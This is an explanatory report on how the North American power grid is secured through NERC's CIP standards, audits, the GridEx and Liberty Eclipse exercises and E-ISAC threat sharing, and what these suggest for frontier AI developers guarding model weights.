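# Exercises, threat sharing and network monitoring in the power grid, and their use for frontier AI developers

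## How the North American grid is secured: rules, audits and voluntary programs

The North American electric grid is the network of power plants, transmission lines and local wires that supplies the United States, Canada and part of the Mexican state of Baja California. No single company or government runs it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US agency that oversees grid reliability. According to its staff guide, the *Reliability Primer* (2024), the system includes nearly 3,500 utility organizations and more than 211,000 miles of high-voltage line. Federal reliability law covers the power plants and high-voltage lines, which regulators call the bulk power system, but not the local wires that run to homes.

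The grid has four regions, called interconnections: Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec. Each behaves like one large machine, so a fault in one company's territory can cause problems for its neighbors. Customers use electricity the instant a generator produces it, so supply and demand must match at every moment. Organizations called reliability coordinators each monitor the territory of several utilities and can order them to act. FERC's staff compare them to air traffic controllers.

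### Who writes the rules

For most of the grid's history, the industry's reliability rules were voluntary. Utilities set up a council in 1968 to write them, but it had no power to punish companies that ignored them. That council was the forerunner of today's North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio, caused partly by trees touching power lines, spread through eastern Canada into New York and New England. FERC's *Reliability Explainer* traces the present system to that blackout. Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which called for an organization to write and enforce mandatory standards, and FERC certified NERC for the job in 2006.

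This arrangement is unusual because the industry supplies much of the expertise behind standards that the government makes legally binding. NERC is a non-profit independent of the utilities, but they can take part in drafting its standards. FERC can approve a standard or order changes to it, but Congress did not give it the power to write one. Six Regional Entities, each responsible for part of the continent, carry out audits and spot checks under NERC's supervision, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*.

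Most of NERC's hundred or more standards deal with ordinary reliability, such as training operators, trimming trees, and balancing supply and demand. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal with deliberate attack, and they became enforceable in the United States in 2008. A utility first rates its computer systems as high, medium or low impact, based on the harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid, and higher ratings require more protection. Open Security Architecture's *NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards* lists 14 CIP standards, which cover areas including staff training, electronic and physical access, software management, incident reporting, recovery plans, suppliers, and the physical protection of important substations, where transmission lines meet and equipment changes the voltage.

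The set of CIP standards keeps growing. Rules on suppliers took effect in 2020, and the newest standard, CIP-015-1, requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their networks by October 2028, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. NERC is also exploring a second, more flexible family of standards, the "100-series", because the existing ones are poorly suited to cloud services. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the 100-series as a framework that would run parallel to the current one.

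### What an audit examines

A compliance audit checks whether a utility can prove that it met each requirement of the standards. Regional auditors audit utilities on a regular schedule, make random spot checks in between, and look for evidence of who authorized an engineer's access, who changed a system's configuration, and when staff last assessed the system's weaknesses. FERC also leads some audits, in which its staff request data, interview employees, visit sites and watch equipment at work, according to *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* by the security vendor Industrial Defender. If a utility has broken a rule, NERC or the Regional Entity sets a base penalty from the risk and severity of the violation, then adjusts it for the utility's record, its cooperation, whether it reported itself and what it can afford. The legal maximum in August 2026 was $1,584,648 per violation per day, according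 to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations. If a violation posed minimal risk and the utility has fully fixed it, NERC can record it as a "compliance exception" and impose no penalty. Most of the penalties that NERC does impose come from settlements.

FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) presents staff findings from the agency's latest audits. Most of the procedures staff examined met the standards, though some potential violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). This finding doesn't show how well a utility with good procedures would withstand a determined intruder, which is harder to assess.

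### Programs outside the audit

Grid officials worry most about state attackers, meaning hacking groups that work for a government or take direction from one. Michael Ball, who heads the industry's threat-sharing center, described several of them to a House of Representatives subcommittee in *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025). One, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, works for China and has been active since mid-2021. It breaks in through poorly protected routers and similar devices, and it seems to want lasting access to American infrastructure more than data, so that it could disrupt services later. Once inside, it "lives off the land," meaning that it uses tools already on the victim's systems and leaves little malicious software to find. Ball also said that no cyberattack had yet cut off power to customers in North America. This is only partly reassuring, because it would also be true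 if a group had gained access and was waiting to use it.

Ball argued to Congress that threats change too quickly for standards alone to be enough, and that utilities also need a steady supply of information. Three non-audit programs are relevant to this.

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) collects threat reports from utilities and government agencies and sends out warnings. NERC has run it as a division and funded it from its own budget since 1999. Utilities choose whether to join and what to share.

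GridEx is an exercise in which utilities and agencies practice responding to a simulated attack on the grid. The E-ISAC has hosted it every two years since 2011, most recently in November 2025. Organizations take part voluntarily and supply their own staff as players.

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) uses government intelligence to help analyze data from utilities' networks. The E-ISAC manages it together with the Department of Energy, and according to Ball it began around 2016. Joining is voluntary, and the department has put about $3 million a year into helping smaller utilities that could not otherwise afford to take part.

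The E-ISAC is part of NERC, which also fines utilities. NERC keeps the E-ISAC organizationally separate from its enforcement staff so that a company can report a break-in without giving evidence to its auditor.

### Four things a security measure can do

Security measures such as audits and exercises can serve four different functions. Prevention stops an intruder from getting in or from reaching what they came for. Detection lets the defender know that an intruder is or was there. Recovery limits the damage and gets things working again. Assurance gives outsiders, such as regulators, customers or neighboring utilities, evidence about an organization's security that they can rely on.

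A security measure can help prevent intrusions but do very little to detect them. Suppose an engineer connects from home to a computer that controls a substation, and the utility asks for both a password and a one-time code from the engineer's phone. The code keeps out a thief who has only the password. But if the thief tricks the engineer into giving up the code as well, the system treats the thief as the engineer.

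Now suppose that the utility also records every login and an analyst reads the records. The analyst will notice a connection at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address and can call someone about it, although the records don't block anyone. A stored copy of the substation's settings lets the utility put the equipment back as it was, but it neither blocks nor reveals the thief. A dated report that every account had the code requirement switched on gives an auditor something to check, but it doesn't make the login harder to break.

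The last of these is the easiest to misjudge. Ball testified that Volt Typhoon gets around such codes when it can, and its use of the victim's own tools makes the records look ordinary. A utility could therefore have every login document in order and still have the group in its network. A company with excellent defenses may also have no way to convince outsiders that it has them.

The CIP standards contain requirements for prevention (access controls, software updates), detection (the new network monitoring rule) and recovery (plans and backups), and audits add assurance that utilities have carried them out. Among the voluntary programs, GridEx appears to focus mostly on recovery, and the E-ISAC and CRISP mostly on detection. None of them seems designed to provide assurance. The separation between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcers makes it safer for utilities to share information, but it also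 means that outsiders learn little from knowing that a utility is a member.

### Why AI developers come into it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, most need to protect their model weights from theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Training them takes enormous amounts of computing, but they can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Governments therefore want to know whether these companies can protect their weights from state attackers.

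Some of the methods Ball described would work on an AI company almost unchanged. North Korea has placed thousands of operatives in remote jobs under false identities, and they seek posts such as data scientist and software engineer, which come with high-level access. Ball also cited a press report that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group best known for breaking into telephone companies, had probably reached Digital Realty, a large data center operator.

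*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research organization RAND, examined the CIP standards alongside the security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records, payment cards and government contractors to find lessons for AI policy. Its starting concern was that although AI developers have good commercial reasons to guard their models, they are also racing one another, and a company that slows down for security may lose ground to one that does not. Several developers had published security commitments, but these varied between companies and had no legal force.

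The RAND team used the grid's history to argue for mandatory rules, since some utilities had not fully followed NERC's rules while they were voluntary. It used other sectors to argue for checking compliance. The US health department at first relied largely on health care organizations to assess themselves, and when it began to audit a sample, it found widespread failures to comply. Defense contractors had attested to their own compliance with cybersecurity requirements, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections. These cases are decent evidence that self-reported security provides poor assurance, but they don't show that audited companies keep out state attackers.

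The team offered their cases as sources of lessons, good and bad, and not as models to copy. They cited a 2019 government review which found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards body recommends, and they reported the familiar complaint that detailed rules encourage companies to tick boxes. They also said that too little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are to show which approach works best. Their 17 interviews, held in early 2025, included few people then working at AI companies.

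Some differences between the two industries would also remain under any regulator. The main argument for common rules on the grid is that one careless utility can cause blackouts for its neighbors. AI developers share no such physical network, and the case for regulating them rests more on what a thief could do with a stolen model. A utility can regain control of a substation, but an AI company cannot retrieve weights that an intruder has copied, even if it changes passwords, fixes the vulnerability and warns others. Preventing theft, and detecting it early enough to interrupt the copying, should therefore matter more to an AI company than to a utility.

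Mitch and his colleagues set out four options for AI. The first three would set security requirements and check them: mandatory government standards, an approval scheme for companies that sell to the federal government, and an industry-run certificate. The fourth relies on voluntary cooperation, with no common requirements to check. It includes shared intelligence, help in writing standards, and access to government teams that test defenses by attacking them, and looks much like the E-ISAC and CRISP. Mitch and his colleagues rated mandatory standards "high" for the level of security achieved and voluntary cooperation "low", partly because only willing companies would take part.

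That ranking is an informed judgment based on little data about outcomes, but it might still be right. Utilities are useful for testing it because the same companies that NERC audits have also spent years in the voluntary programs.

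## GridEx and other exercises: what is practiced and what is measured

GridEx is the easiest of the voluntary programs to examine from outside, because the E-ISAC publishes a report after each exercise. It is harder to know what sort of evidence an exercise provides, because the word can mean anything from a morning's conversation to a week of live hacking, and these can reveal very different faults.

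### Three kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a situation, such as fires at two large substations while the telephones are dead, and asks each participant what they would do. Tabletops are inexpensive, and busy executives will usually give up a day for one. They are good at finding gaps between organizations. For example, a utility's chief executive may be counting on the government to lend generators, and a government official can explain that no such plan exists. But nobody operates any equipment, so when a manager says "we'd switch to the backup system", the exercise can't show whether the backup works.

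A functional drill has people do their real jobs in response to simulated events. For example, an operator gets a call about an alarm, then has to find the right procedure, reach the right people and decide what to shut off. Because the phone calls are real, a drill can expose an out-of-date contact list or a procedure that nobody can follow under pressure. The weakness is that the simulated attacker follows a script, which doesn't change even if the defenders do something clever.

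In a live exercise, a red team (hackers who play the enemy) attacks real equipment while the defenders, or blue team, try to find them and keep the equipment running. The defenders can fail simply because they don't notice the intruder. It is hard to find somewhere to run such an exercise because grid operators need their systems to stay on, and few would allow even simulated attacks on them, according to *Does practice make perfect?*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center.

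GridEx consists of a functional drill for operating staff and a tabletop exercise for executives. The main live exercise for American utilities is Liberty Eclipse, which the Department of Energy runs on an island off New York.

| Exercise | Who plays | What the attack consists of | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx Executive Tabletop | Industry executives and senior officials | A story that the players discuss | Gaps in authority, planning and coordination |
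| GridEx Distributed Play | Staff at each organization, in their normal roles | Scripted events, sometimes on a training simulator | Failures in procedures and communication |
| Liberty Eclipse | Utilities' security and operations staff | Red-team attacks on an isolated power system | Failures to detect or contain an intruder |

### How GridEx works, from planning to report

Each organization that signs up for GridEx appoints planners, who write its local version of the exercise. Jesse Sythe, who now manages GridEx for the E-ISAC, was a planner who coordinated five GridExes from 2013 at the Connecticut control center of Eversource, a New England utility, according to Texas RE (2024), the Regional Entity for the Texas grid. He wrote events for the players, built scenarios for the operators' simulator, and listed things to fix afterwards. Before that he had operated nuclear reactors on an aircraft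 carrier and then worked as a transmission operator, according to Gate 15 (2026), a security consultancy that interviewed him on its podcast. Planners with this kind of background know which failures would seriously disrupt their own control room.

The E-ISAC supplies the overall scenario and a set of common materials. The most important is the master scenario events list, a timetable of everything that will go wrong. Each entry is an inject, a scripted event that someone gives to a player at a set time. A typical entry describes how the news arrives (a phone call, an email, a change on the simulator) and how a well-prepared player should respond. Planners cut, add and rewrite entries until the list fits their own equipment.

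Suppose a planner wants to practice for a combined physical and digital attack on one substation. At 9:10 a guard phones the control room to report a hole in the fence. At 9:25 the simulator shows a transformer, the equipment that changes the voltage, starting to overheat. At 9:40 an analyst in the office network team gets an email about a strange login to an engineer's account. The planner wants to see whether anyone connects the three events, and whether someone then warns the reliability coordinator and the E-ISAC. If the analyst treats the login as a routine password problem and takes it no further, the planner writes that down. Such notes are probably the most useful thing GridEx produces, and they stay inside the company.

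The drill is called Distributed Play because it happens at hundreds of sites. Sythe (2024), *GridEx VII Lessons Learned Report*, a set of slides for Texas utilities, calls it a "real-time, decentralized, operational exercise". The E-ISAC divides the two days into "moves", each of which covers a stage of the scenario. Organizations go through the moves at the same time, so an operator can call a neighboring utility and reach someone who is dealing with the same imaginary attack. A control cell manages play across the continent, according to the *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page* from the SANS Institute, a security training company that handled training certificates for the players.

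The Executive Tabletop is a separate, one-day event where executives and senior officials discuss a version of the same crisis, focusing on problems no single utility can solve, such as who decides which cities get power back first. The E-ISAC then surveys the organizations that took part in Distributed Play, combines their answers with what the executives said, and publishes observations and recommendations.

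Manny Cancel, who led the E-ISAC until recently, has taken part in every GridEx, at first as chief information officer of Con Edison, New York City's electric utility. He told ASIS International (2024), an association of security professionals, that the scenarios were realistic but could be overwhelming. The aim was to answer hard questions about how utilities would communicate with each other and with the government, how responding to a break-in changes when a physical attack is under way, and what gets restored first. GridEx players assume from the start that the attackers have succeeded, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether a real group could get in.

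### GridEx VII and the problem of the telephones

Distributed Play for GridEx VII took place on November 14 and 15, 2023. The scenario was a coordinated cyber and physical attack by a hostile state. The 252 participating organizations included electric utilities, gas and telecommunications companies, and government bodies from the United States and Canada, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. The gas and telecommunications companies matter because many power plants burn gas from pipelines, and utility staff need telephones to coordinate repairs.

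According to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII’s security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*, the Executive Tabletop's recommendations covered keeping voice and data communications going, running the electricity markets through a long disruption, and coordinating better with the federal governments. In much of North America, grid operators use markets to decide which power plants run and what they earn. If the computers behind a market go down for a week, the operators need another way to choose plants, and the plants' owners need some assurance that they will get paid.

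Individual organizations also learned what they could improve. ISO New England, which runs the grid and the electricity market in six states, wanted to improve its 21-day forecast of energy shortages after GridEx, according to the *GridEx* page of the trade publication RTO Insider. The forecast presumably looked fine in normal use, and its limits became clear when staff had to rely on it in a simulated emergency.

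The recommendation about backup voice communications addresses utilities' reliance on telephone networks that themselves need electricity. After a large blackout, a utility starts a few generators, connects a few lines, and adds customers gradually so that supply and demand stay in balance. At every step, people in control rooms have to talk to plant operators, field crews and neighboring utilities. The telephone networks' backup batteries and generators eventually run down, so in a long blackout utilities can lose the phones they need to restore power.

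The executives and officials who took part in the Tabletop met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the E-ISAC's recommendations, including this one. The E-ISAC then began work on an action plan for industry and government. Cancel told reporters that lessons were useless unless people acted on them, and that several companies had already begun carrying out some of the recommendations.

That is a respectable beginning, but much remains to be done. The E-ISAC cannot order a utility to buy satellite phones or radios, and the phones have to work between companies, so several of them must choose compatible equipment and practice with it. A promise from "several companies" could mean anything from a finished radio network to a budget request. A count of control rooms that have reached their neighbors with the ordinary telephone network switched off would settle the matter. Daily Energy Insider's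 account from spring 2024 gives no such count, and it was probably too early for one.

Another lesson from GridEx VII led to more action. Smaller utilities had trouble taking part in such a large exercise. The E-ISAC could solve that by itself by producing simpler materials, and it did so in time for the next GridEx. American Public Power Association (2025), the trade group for utilities owned by cities and other public bodies, lists the new formats among the actions that followed from GridEx VII. Recommendations that a single willing organization can carry out seem much more likely to be adopted than those that need telephone companies, two national governments and a lot of money.

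### GridEx VIII and the drones

GridEx VIII ran on November 18 and 19, 2025, followed by the Executive Tabletop on November 20. NERC published a report on the lessons on March 2, 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). It covers the scenario, participation, recommendations from both the main exercise and the tabletop, and changes planned for GridEx IX in 2027.

The attacker was again a hostile state. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). In one part, several drones targeted a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station, the outdoor equipment that connects the plant to the grid. Utility Dive covered the players' reactions in some detail.

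The players didn't know what they were allowed to do. They told NERC that different government agencies had issued various guidance on which laws apply to detecting drones and which technologies a utility could legally use. Utilities mostly can't legally shoot down or jam a drone, because the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace, treats drones like any other aircraft and grants very few exceptions to the ban on interfering with them. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, told the publication that utilities could use sensors to learn what normal drone traffic near a site looks like, but could deal with a drone only once it was safely on the ground, "which is often too late".

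NERC's main recommendation on drones was that the American and Canadian governments work with industry to identify legal technology for dealing with them, and clarify what help government could give. NERC also wanted clearer guidance on detecting drones. These requests were reasonable, and somewhat more pressing because the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on February 28, two days before the report came out, and the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly urged energy companies to increase their security.

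The exercise discovered little of this. The E-ISAC had already run a pilot project on drone detection at substations and power plants, and reported in 2022 that only four federal agencies were legally allowed to intercept a drone. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another government research center, quotes that finding in a flyer on drones, along with the E-ISAC's advice that utilities hold a tabletop exercise on the subject every year. Hundreds of organizations ran into the same legal barrier in the 2025 exercise.

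I'd be unfair to GridEx to leave it there, though.

The exercise gave NERC a sense of how many companies the rule would leave stuck in an emergency, and NERC could now take the problem to two governments with the industry's experience as evidence. Separately, a defense law that the president signed in December 2025 created a framework for state and local police to detect, track and stop credible drone threats, according to Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, which sells airspace security. Congress passed the law within weeks of the exercise and months before the report, so GridEx VIII probably had little to do with it.

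### Who takes part

The number of organizations in GridEx fell from 293 in GridEx VI (2021) to 252 in GridEx VII, the second decline in a row. It then rose to more than 370 in GridEx VIII, a 48 percent increase according to the American Public Power Association. Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70 percent, according to SecurityWeek (2025).

These counts are only roughly comparable, since the E-ISAC has changed its registration rules between exercises. A holding company that owns five utilities, for example, could reasonably count as one organization or as five. Eligibility also affects the counts, and Sythe's slides give the audience for GridEx VII as "E-ISAC Members and Partners". The counts therefore don't prove that utilities had lost interest in 2023, when the number dipped, or that they were better prepared in 2025, when it jumped.

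Some of the jump happened because taking part became easier. Graham (2025), the security and compliance chief of Basin Electric, a cooperative that supplies power across nine states, describes the new options in *GridEx VIII*. A full GridEx takes a team of planners and enough staff to run the exercise while others maintain the power supply, and a small-town utility may have neither. "GridEx-in-a-Box" is a shorter version with two scenarios, one physical and one cyber, for which the planner selects the ready-made injects that suit the utility's systems. A tabletop kit is even simpler, consisting of a slide deck with notes for whoever leads the discussion.

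The kits are a sensible response to the problem, because a small utility is better off talking through an attack for an afternoon than doing nothing. But they make the headline number harder to interpret, because the same name covers a large utility that spends two days running a simulator and a small one that spends two hours with a slide deck. Utilities can also leave out injects, so even without bad intent, a utility can skip the ones it would have handled worst.

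### What the E-ISAC can measure

The E-ISAC could not observe what happened inside the 252 organizations that registered for GridEx VII, so it surveyed them afterwards, and 82 answered. The public lessons from Distributed Play therefore draw heavily on what about a third of the organizations chose to report about themselves. The respondents may have been the best organized or those with complaints, and outsiders cannot tell which.

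The best-known figure from the exercise, NERC's announced total of more than 15,000 participants, was also estimated rather than counted. The E-ISAC multiplied an average of 61 players per organization by 252 organizations, which gives 15,372. If the average came from the 82 organizations that answered the survey, only about 5,000 of those players appear in the replies. If the other 170 organizations were smaller and had 30 players each, the total would be about 10,000. NERC described the figure as an estimate in its report on GridEx VII but not in its announcement.

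This affects comparisons over time. The reported number of participants roughly doubled between GridEx V in 2019, which had 7,000, and the 2023 exercise, but the number of organizations fell twice over the same period. Each organization may have brought in many more people, or most of the growth may have come from a change in how participants were counted.

NERC judged that GridEx V met six of its seven objectives, according to Daily Energy Insider's *NERC argues for greater coordination, review of emergency response plans nationwide*. The six included exercising incident response plans, engaging senior leadership and gathering lessons learned. The exercise fell short on getting more suppliers to take part. These objectives measure activity, so the objective of exercising response plans is met even if a utility finds that its plan is useless. NERC's judgment fairly describes how well it organized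 the event, but shows almost nothing about how the grid would have fared in a real attack.

NERC publishes no score for any utility or for the industry as a whole. Public scores would be misleading because planners choose their own injects, so a utility with an easy list would outscore one with a hard list. They would also give planners a strong incentive to write easy lists and players a strong incentive to hide mistakes. A drill is most useful when people feel free to fail, which is hard in front of a regulator. Gate 15's notes on its interview with Sythe list "getting comfortable being wrong" among the topics.

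Outsiders can conclude very little from a utility's participation in GridEx. The E-ISAC could probably publish some results without naming organizations. For example, it could ask every organization to try the same three or four tasks, such as reaching its reliability coordinator without the normal telephone system, and report how many succeeded within an hour. Repeating the tasks every two years would show whether the industry was improving and would also test the backup communications recommendation.

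### Counting GridEx toward an audit

GridEx overlaps with the CIP standards on one requirement, that utilities test their plans for responding to a cyber incident. CIP-008 requires a test at least once every 15 calendar months for higher-impact systems, and CIP-003, which sets lighter requirements for low-impact systems, requires one at least every 36 months. Graham writes that GridEx, the boxed version and the tabletop kit can all help utilities meet both requirements.

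GridEx takes place every 24 months, so a utility with only low-impact systems could stay within its 36-month interval by taking part each time. A utility under CIP-008 would also need an exercise in between. If it tested its plan in GridEx VII in November 2023, its next test would be due by February 2025, nine months before GridEx VIII. Graham suggests using the kits in those off years.

This gives utilities a practical reason to join, since they have to hold some test anyway and the E-ISAC provides a realistic one for free. That may explain part of the growth among smaller utilities, although nobody seems to have measured it. Because GridEx can count as the required test, auditors will sometimes look at GridEx paperwork. The standard requires that the test take place on time, and a utility can meet that requirement even if its response went badly. This rule is good for honest practice, but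 employees who know that an auditor may read their notes could still be tempted to write blander ones.

### Liberty Eclipse: live attacks on a real grid

Plum Island, off the eastern end of Long Island, has a small power grid isolated from all others. This makes it one of the few places where hackers can attack electrical equipment without any risk to customers.

The grid came out of a research program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military. The program, RADICS, was meant to produce tools that could detect a cyberattack on the power grid and help restore power within seven days, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. The 2018 exercise was the fourth and largest under the program. According to the Department of Energy (2018), it began with a tabletop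 exercise on October 11 about a national cyber incident that hit several power, oil and gas companies, followed by a technical exercise on the island from November 1 to 7.

On the island, two mock utilities had to synchronize their power systems while a red team attacked them. DARPA's contractors connected their defensive tools to the grid to test how well the tools detected unusual network activity, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* reported that other researchers tried using a balloon to give crews an aerial view of the restoration, and scanning for Wi-Fi hotspots and electromagnetic signals to work out where power was flowing. A black start means restarting a grid that has lost all power. Russian hackers had already attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, and Walter Weiss, the program's manager, wanted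 utilities to see what a cyberattack looked like before they faced a real one.

Liberty Eclipse has since become an annual training exercise under the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, with support from two national laboratories and the University of Illinois, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Utility staff make up the blue team and try to keep the power on. Specialists from the national laboratories play the attackers, according to the Department of Energy's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse*. The testbed has about a dozen substations, with current equipment of the kind that cooperatives use, according to *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops This Fall* from NRECA, the trade association for rural electric cooperatives. In the exercise NRECA describes, the attack scenarios changed twice a day, and the organizers deliberately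 degraded the players' communications.

Executives at the GridEx VII Tabletop concluded that the industry needed backup voice communications. At Liberty Eclipse, by contrast, the players have to keep a grid running when they can't talk to each other properly, and they find out within minutes whether they can cope.

The red team and players discuss how the organizers carry out each attack, what it does and how a defender could have discovered it, according to the Department of Energy's *Liberty Eclipse* page. This is an advantage over a scripted exercise, because a utility analyst who misses an intrusion can ask the person responsible what traces it left. National Guard cyber units train alongside the utilities. Their members mostly know office networks (IT), and on the island they get to handle the operational technology (OT) that controls substations.

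After the exercise, Ronald Navarra of the Guam Power Authority told the American Public Power Association that limiting the damage depended on fast, structured communication between control center operators and the cyber team. Fred Christie of Easton Utilities, which serves a small town in Maryland, valued the chance to test defenses against threats modeled on those of hostile states, and said the relationships from two years of taking part would last for life. Participants have also included large utilities such as Southern Company, and federal agencies and international partners joined the 2025 exercise, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering Resilience* (2025).

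The Department of Energy's *CESER Exercise Library*, named after its cybersecurity office, describes the program as "tremendously successful in reducing risk". But the department sponsors the program, and the participants' enthusiasm, although it seems sincere, is to be expected from people who volunteered. Showing that risk fell would require comparing utilities that went to the island with similar ones that did not, for example on how quickly they notice a red team in their own networks.

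The Plum Island exercise has limits that better measurement wouldn't remove. A dozen substations can't host 370 organizations, so most utilities will never take part. Those that do are defending a grid that isn't theirs, with settings chosen by others, during a week when they know somebody is attacking. A group like Volt Typhoon would arrive unannounced and might do nothing noticeable for years. Staff may come home much better at recognizing an intruder, but they still need to look for one in their own network and have some idea of what to look for.

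## How the E-ISAC turns utilities' reports into warnings

An analyst who has spent a week on Plum Island knows what an intruder looked like in that exercise. To find one on her own utility's network, she also needs to know what attackers are trying at other utilities this month. Those utilities may have the evidence in their records, and the E-ISAC's main job is to get it to her in time.

### Where sharing centers came from

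An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is an organization through which companies in one industry share what they know about attacks on them. Sharing helps because utilities use much of the same equipment, so a group that has learned to break into one can often use the same method on the next. The first victim gains little from reporting an attack, but its report lets other utilities fix the weakness before they are attacked.

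The idea dates from May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63. By then, computers ran much of the country's power, banking, telephone and water services, and private companies owned most of these systems. The government had intelligence about attackers, but the companies running the systems had little. The directive encouraged companies to set up centers that would gather reports, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to industry and government, but left the design to them. Banks opened their center in 1999, and NERC started the one for electricity the same year.

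The E-ISAC is about nine years older than the enforceable CIP standards, and utilities were sending security reports to NERC well before it had auditors who might want to read them.

### From a strange login to a warning

Suppose an analyst at a rural electric cooperative notices a 2 a.m. login through the gateway that staff use to work from home. The account belongs to an engineer who retired in the spring. Nothing has broken, and the analyst can't tell whether this is an attack or an old laptop that still connects automatically.

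The cooperative should report it anyway, according to the E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide*. The guide's examples of what to report include unexplained activity on remote access equipment, phishing emails, malicious software, drones over substations, strangers photographing a site, and gunfire damage. The E-ISAC prefers an early, incomplete report to a late, complete one, since the utility can add details afterwards.

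The analyst can email the report, phone it in, or post it on the portal, a secure website for members and partners. She uses the portal and chooses to leave out the cooperative's name. A good report includes the network address the login came from, the time, the system affected, the intruder's apparent method, any suspects, and whether the cooperative has told the police.

The address is an indicator, so other utilities can search their own records for it. Knowing the intruder's method is often more useful against state attackers, because they can switch addresses quickly and those that live off the land leave few malicious files to match. If the report describes an intruder using a forgotten account and then running the network's own administrative tools, another utility can look for that pattern even if every address is different.

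E-ISAC analysts then add context, such as whether other members have reported the address, whether it appears in CRISP's network data, and whether government contacts or security firms have linked it to a known group. This may change how seriously everyone takes the report. An odd login at one cooperative could easily be a mistake, but it probably isn't one if three utilities with the same model of gateway see it within a week.

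Before the warning goes to a wider audience, the analysts remove anything that identifies the cooperative, unless it has explicitly agreed to let them keep it. Deleting the name may not be enough. If only two utilities in a state use a particular gateway, mentioning both the state and the gateway nearly identifies the cooperative, so the analysts have to leave out a detail that readers could have used.

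Finally, they give the warning a handling label and post it. Members can also subscribe to an automated feed, ESSIX, that sends indicators and bulletins in a format their security tools can read. A small utility may have one person working on security, who might not open the portal until Thursday. With the feed, the utility's tools can start looking for Tuesday's address the same day.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

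The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color codes that security teams around the world use to agree on how widely information may be shared. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol. Whoever provides the information chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share it more widely than the label allows has to ask first. The current version has four colors, one of which has a stricter form. The cooperative's login could lead to information under each of them.

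| Label | Who may see the information | How the E-ISAC might use it for the strange login |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly | The analyst tells two E-ISAC staff on the phone which cooperative it was |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | A note to utilities with the same gateway describes a weakness that has no fix yet |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know | A security firm receives the note and may warn the utilities it protects |
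| GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public | A portal post gives the whole industry the address and the method |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A public notice advises companies to close the accounts of people who have left |

The difference between the two kinds of AMBER matters because some of the E-ISAC's partners sell to utilities. Its program for equipment manufacturers and security firms had 22 members in December 2025, according to Ball. A security firm that monitors the networks of 30 small utilities can use an AMBER report to warn all of them, but it can use an AMBER+STRICT report only to protect itself.

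The labels have no legal force of their own, unlike government classification, under which people need a security clearance to read secrets and can go to prison for leaking them. The main penalty for ignoring a label is that people stop sharing information with you. This deters people in an industry where security staff know each other, although it works less well on someone about to change jobs.

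A strict label protects whoever supplied the information but reduces the number of people who can act on it. If the E-ISAC marked a hostile address RED, most of the utilities that ought to block it would never hear of it. The E-ISAC can instead split the report, marking the cooperative's name RED and the address GREEN. This works well for an address, but less well when the useful lesson depends on exactly how the victim had set up its network.

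### When a post on the portal is too slow

Posting is suitable for reporting a strange login but not for warning the industry about an ongoing attack on control centers. The E-ISAC asks members to report active incidents by phone to its watch team, which is on duty at all hours. If a threat needs immediate action across the industry, the E-ISAC can send everyone a short, urgent notice called an all-points bulletin. It can also hold a broadcast call, a conference call arranged at short notice for large numbers of utilities. Ball told Congress that broadcast calls often happen within hours of a major event.

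A call lets people ask questions. An engineer who reads that a certain router is vulnerable may want to know whether an older model has the same fault, and somebody on the call may have already checked. But facts gathered a few hours after an attack are often wrong, and if the E-ISAC held a call for every rumor, utilities would soon leave the calls to junior staff.

Ball's example was Volt Typhoon, which Microsoft and the US government described publicly in May 2023. The E-ISAC moved quickly once that report came out. But most of the industry learned of the group nearly two years after it began, although utilities in CRISP had heard some months earlier. The "within hours" response time is measured from when somebody notices the attacker, and with a careful state attacker nearly all the delay comes before that.

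### Finding weaknesses without waiting for a report

The E-ISAC also runs a service called VISOR, which looks for weaknesses without relying on utilities to notice them. Its analysts search Shodan and Censys, public search engines that list devices reachable from the internet, for members' equipment that runs outdated software or has unsafe settings. When they find a serious enough problem, they confirm that the device is still online and send the utility a report with suggested fixes.

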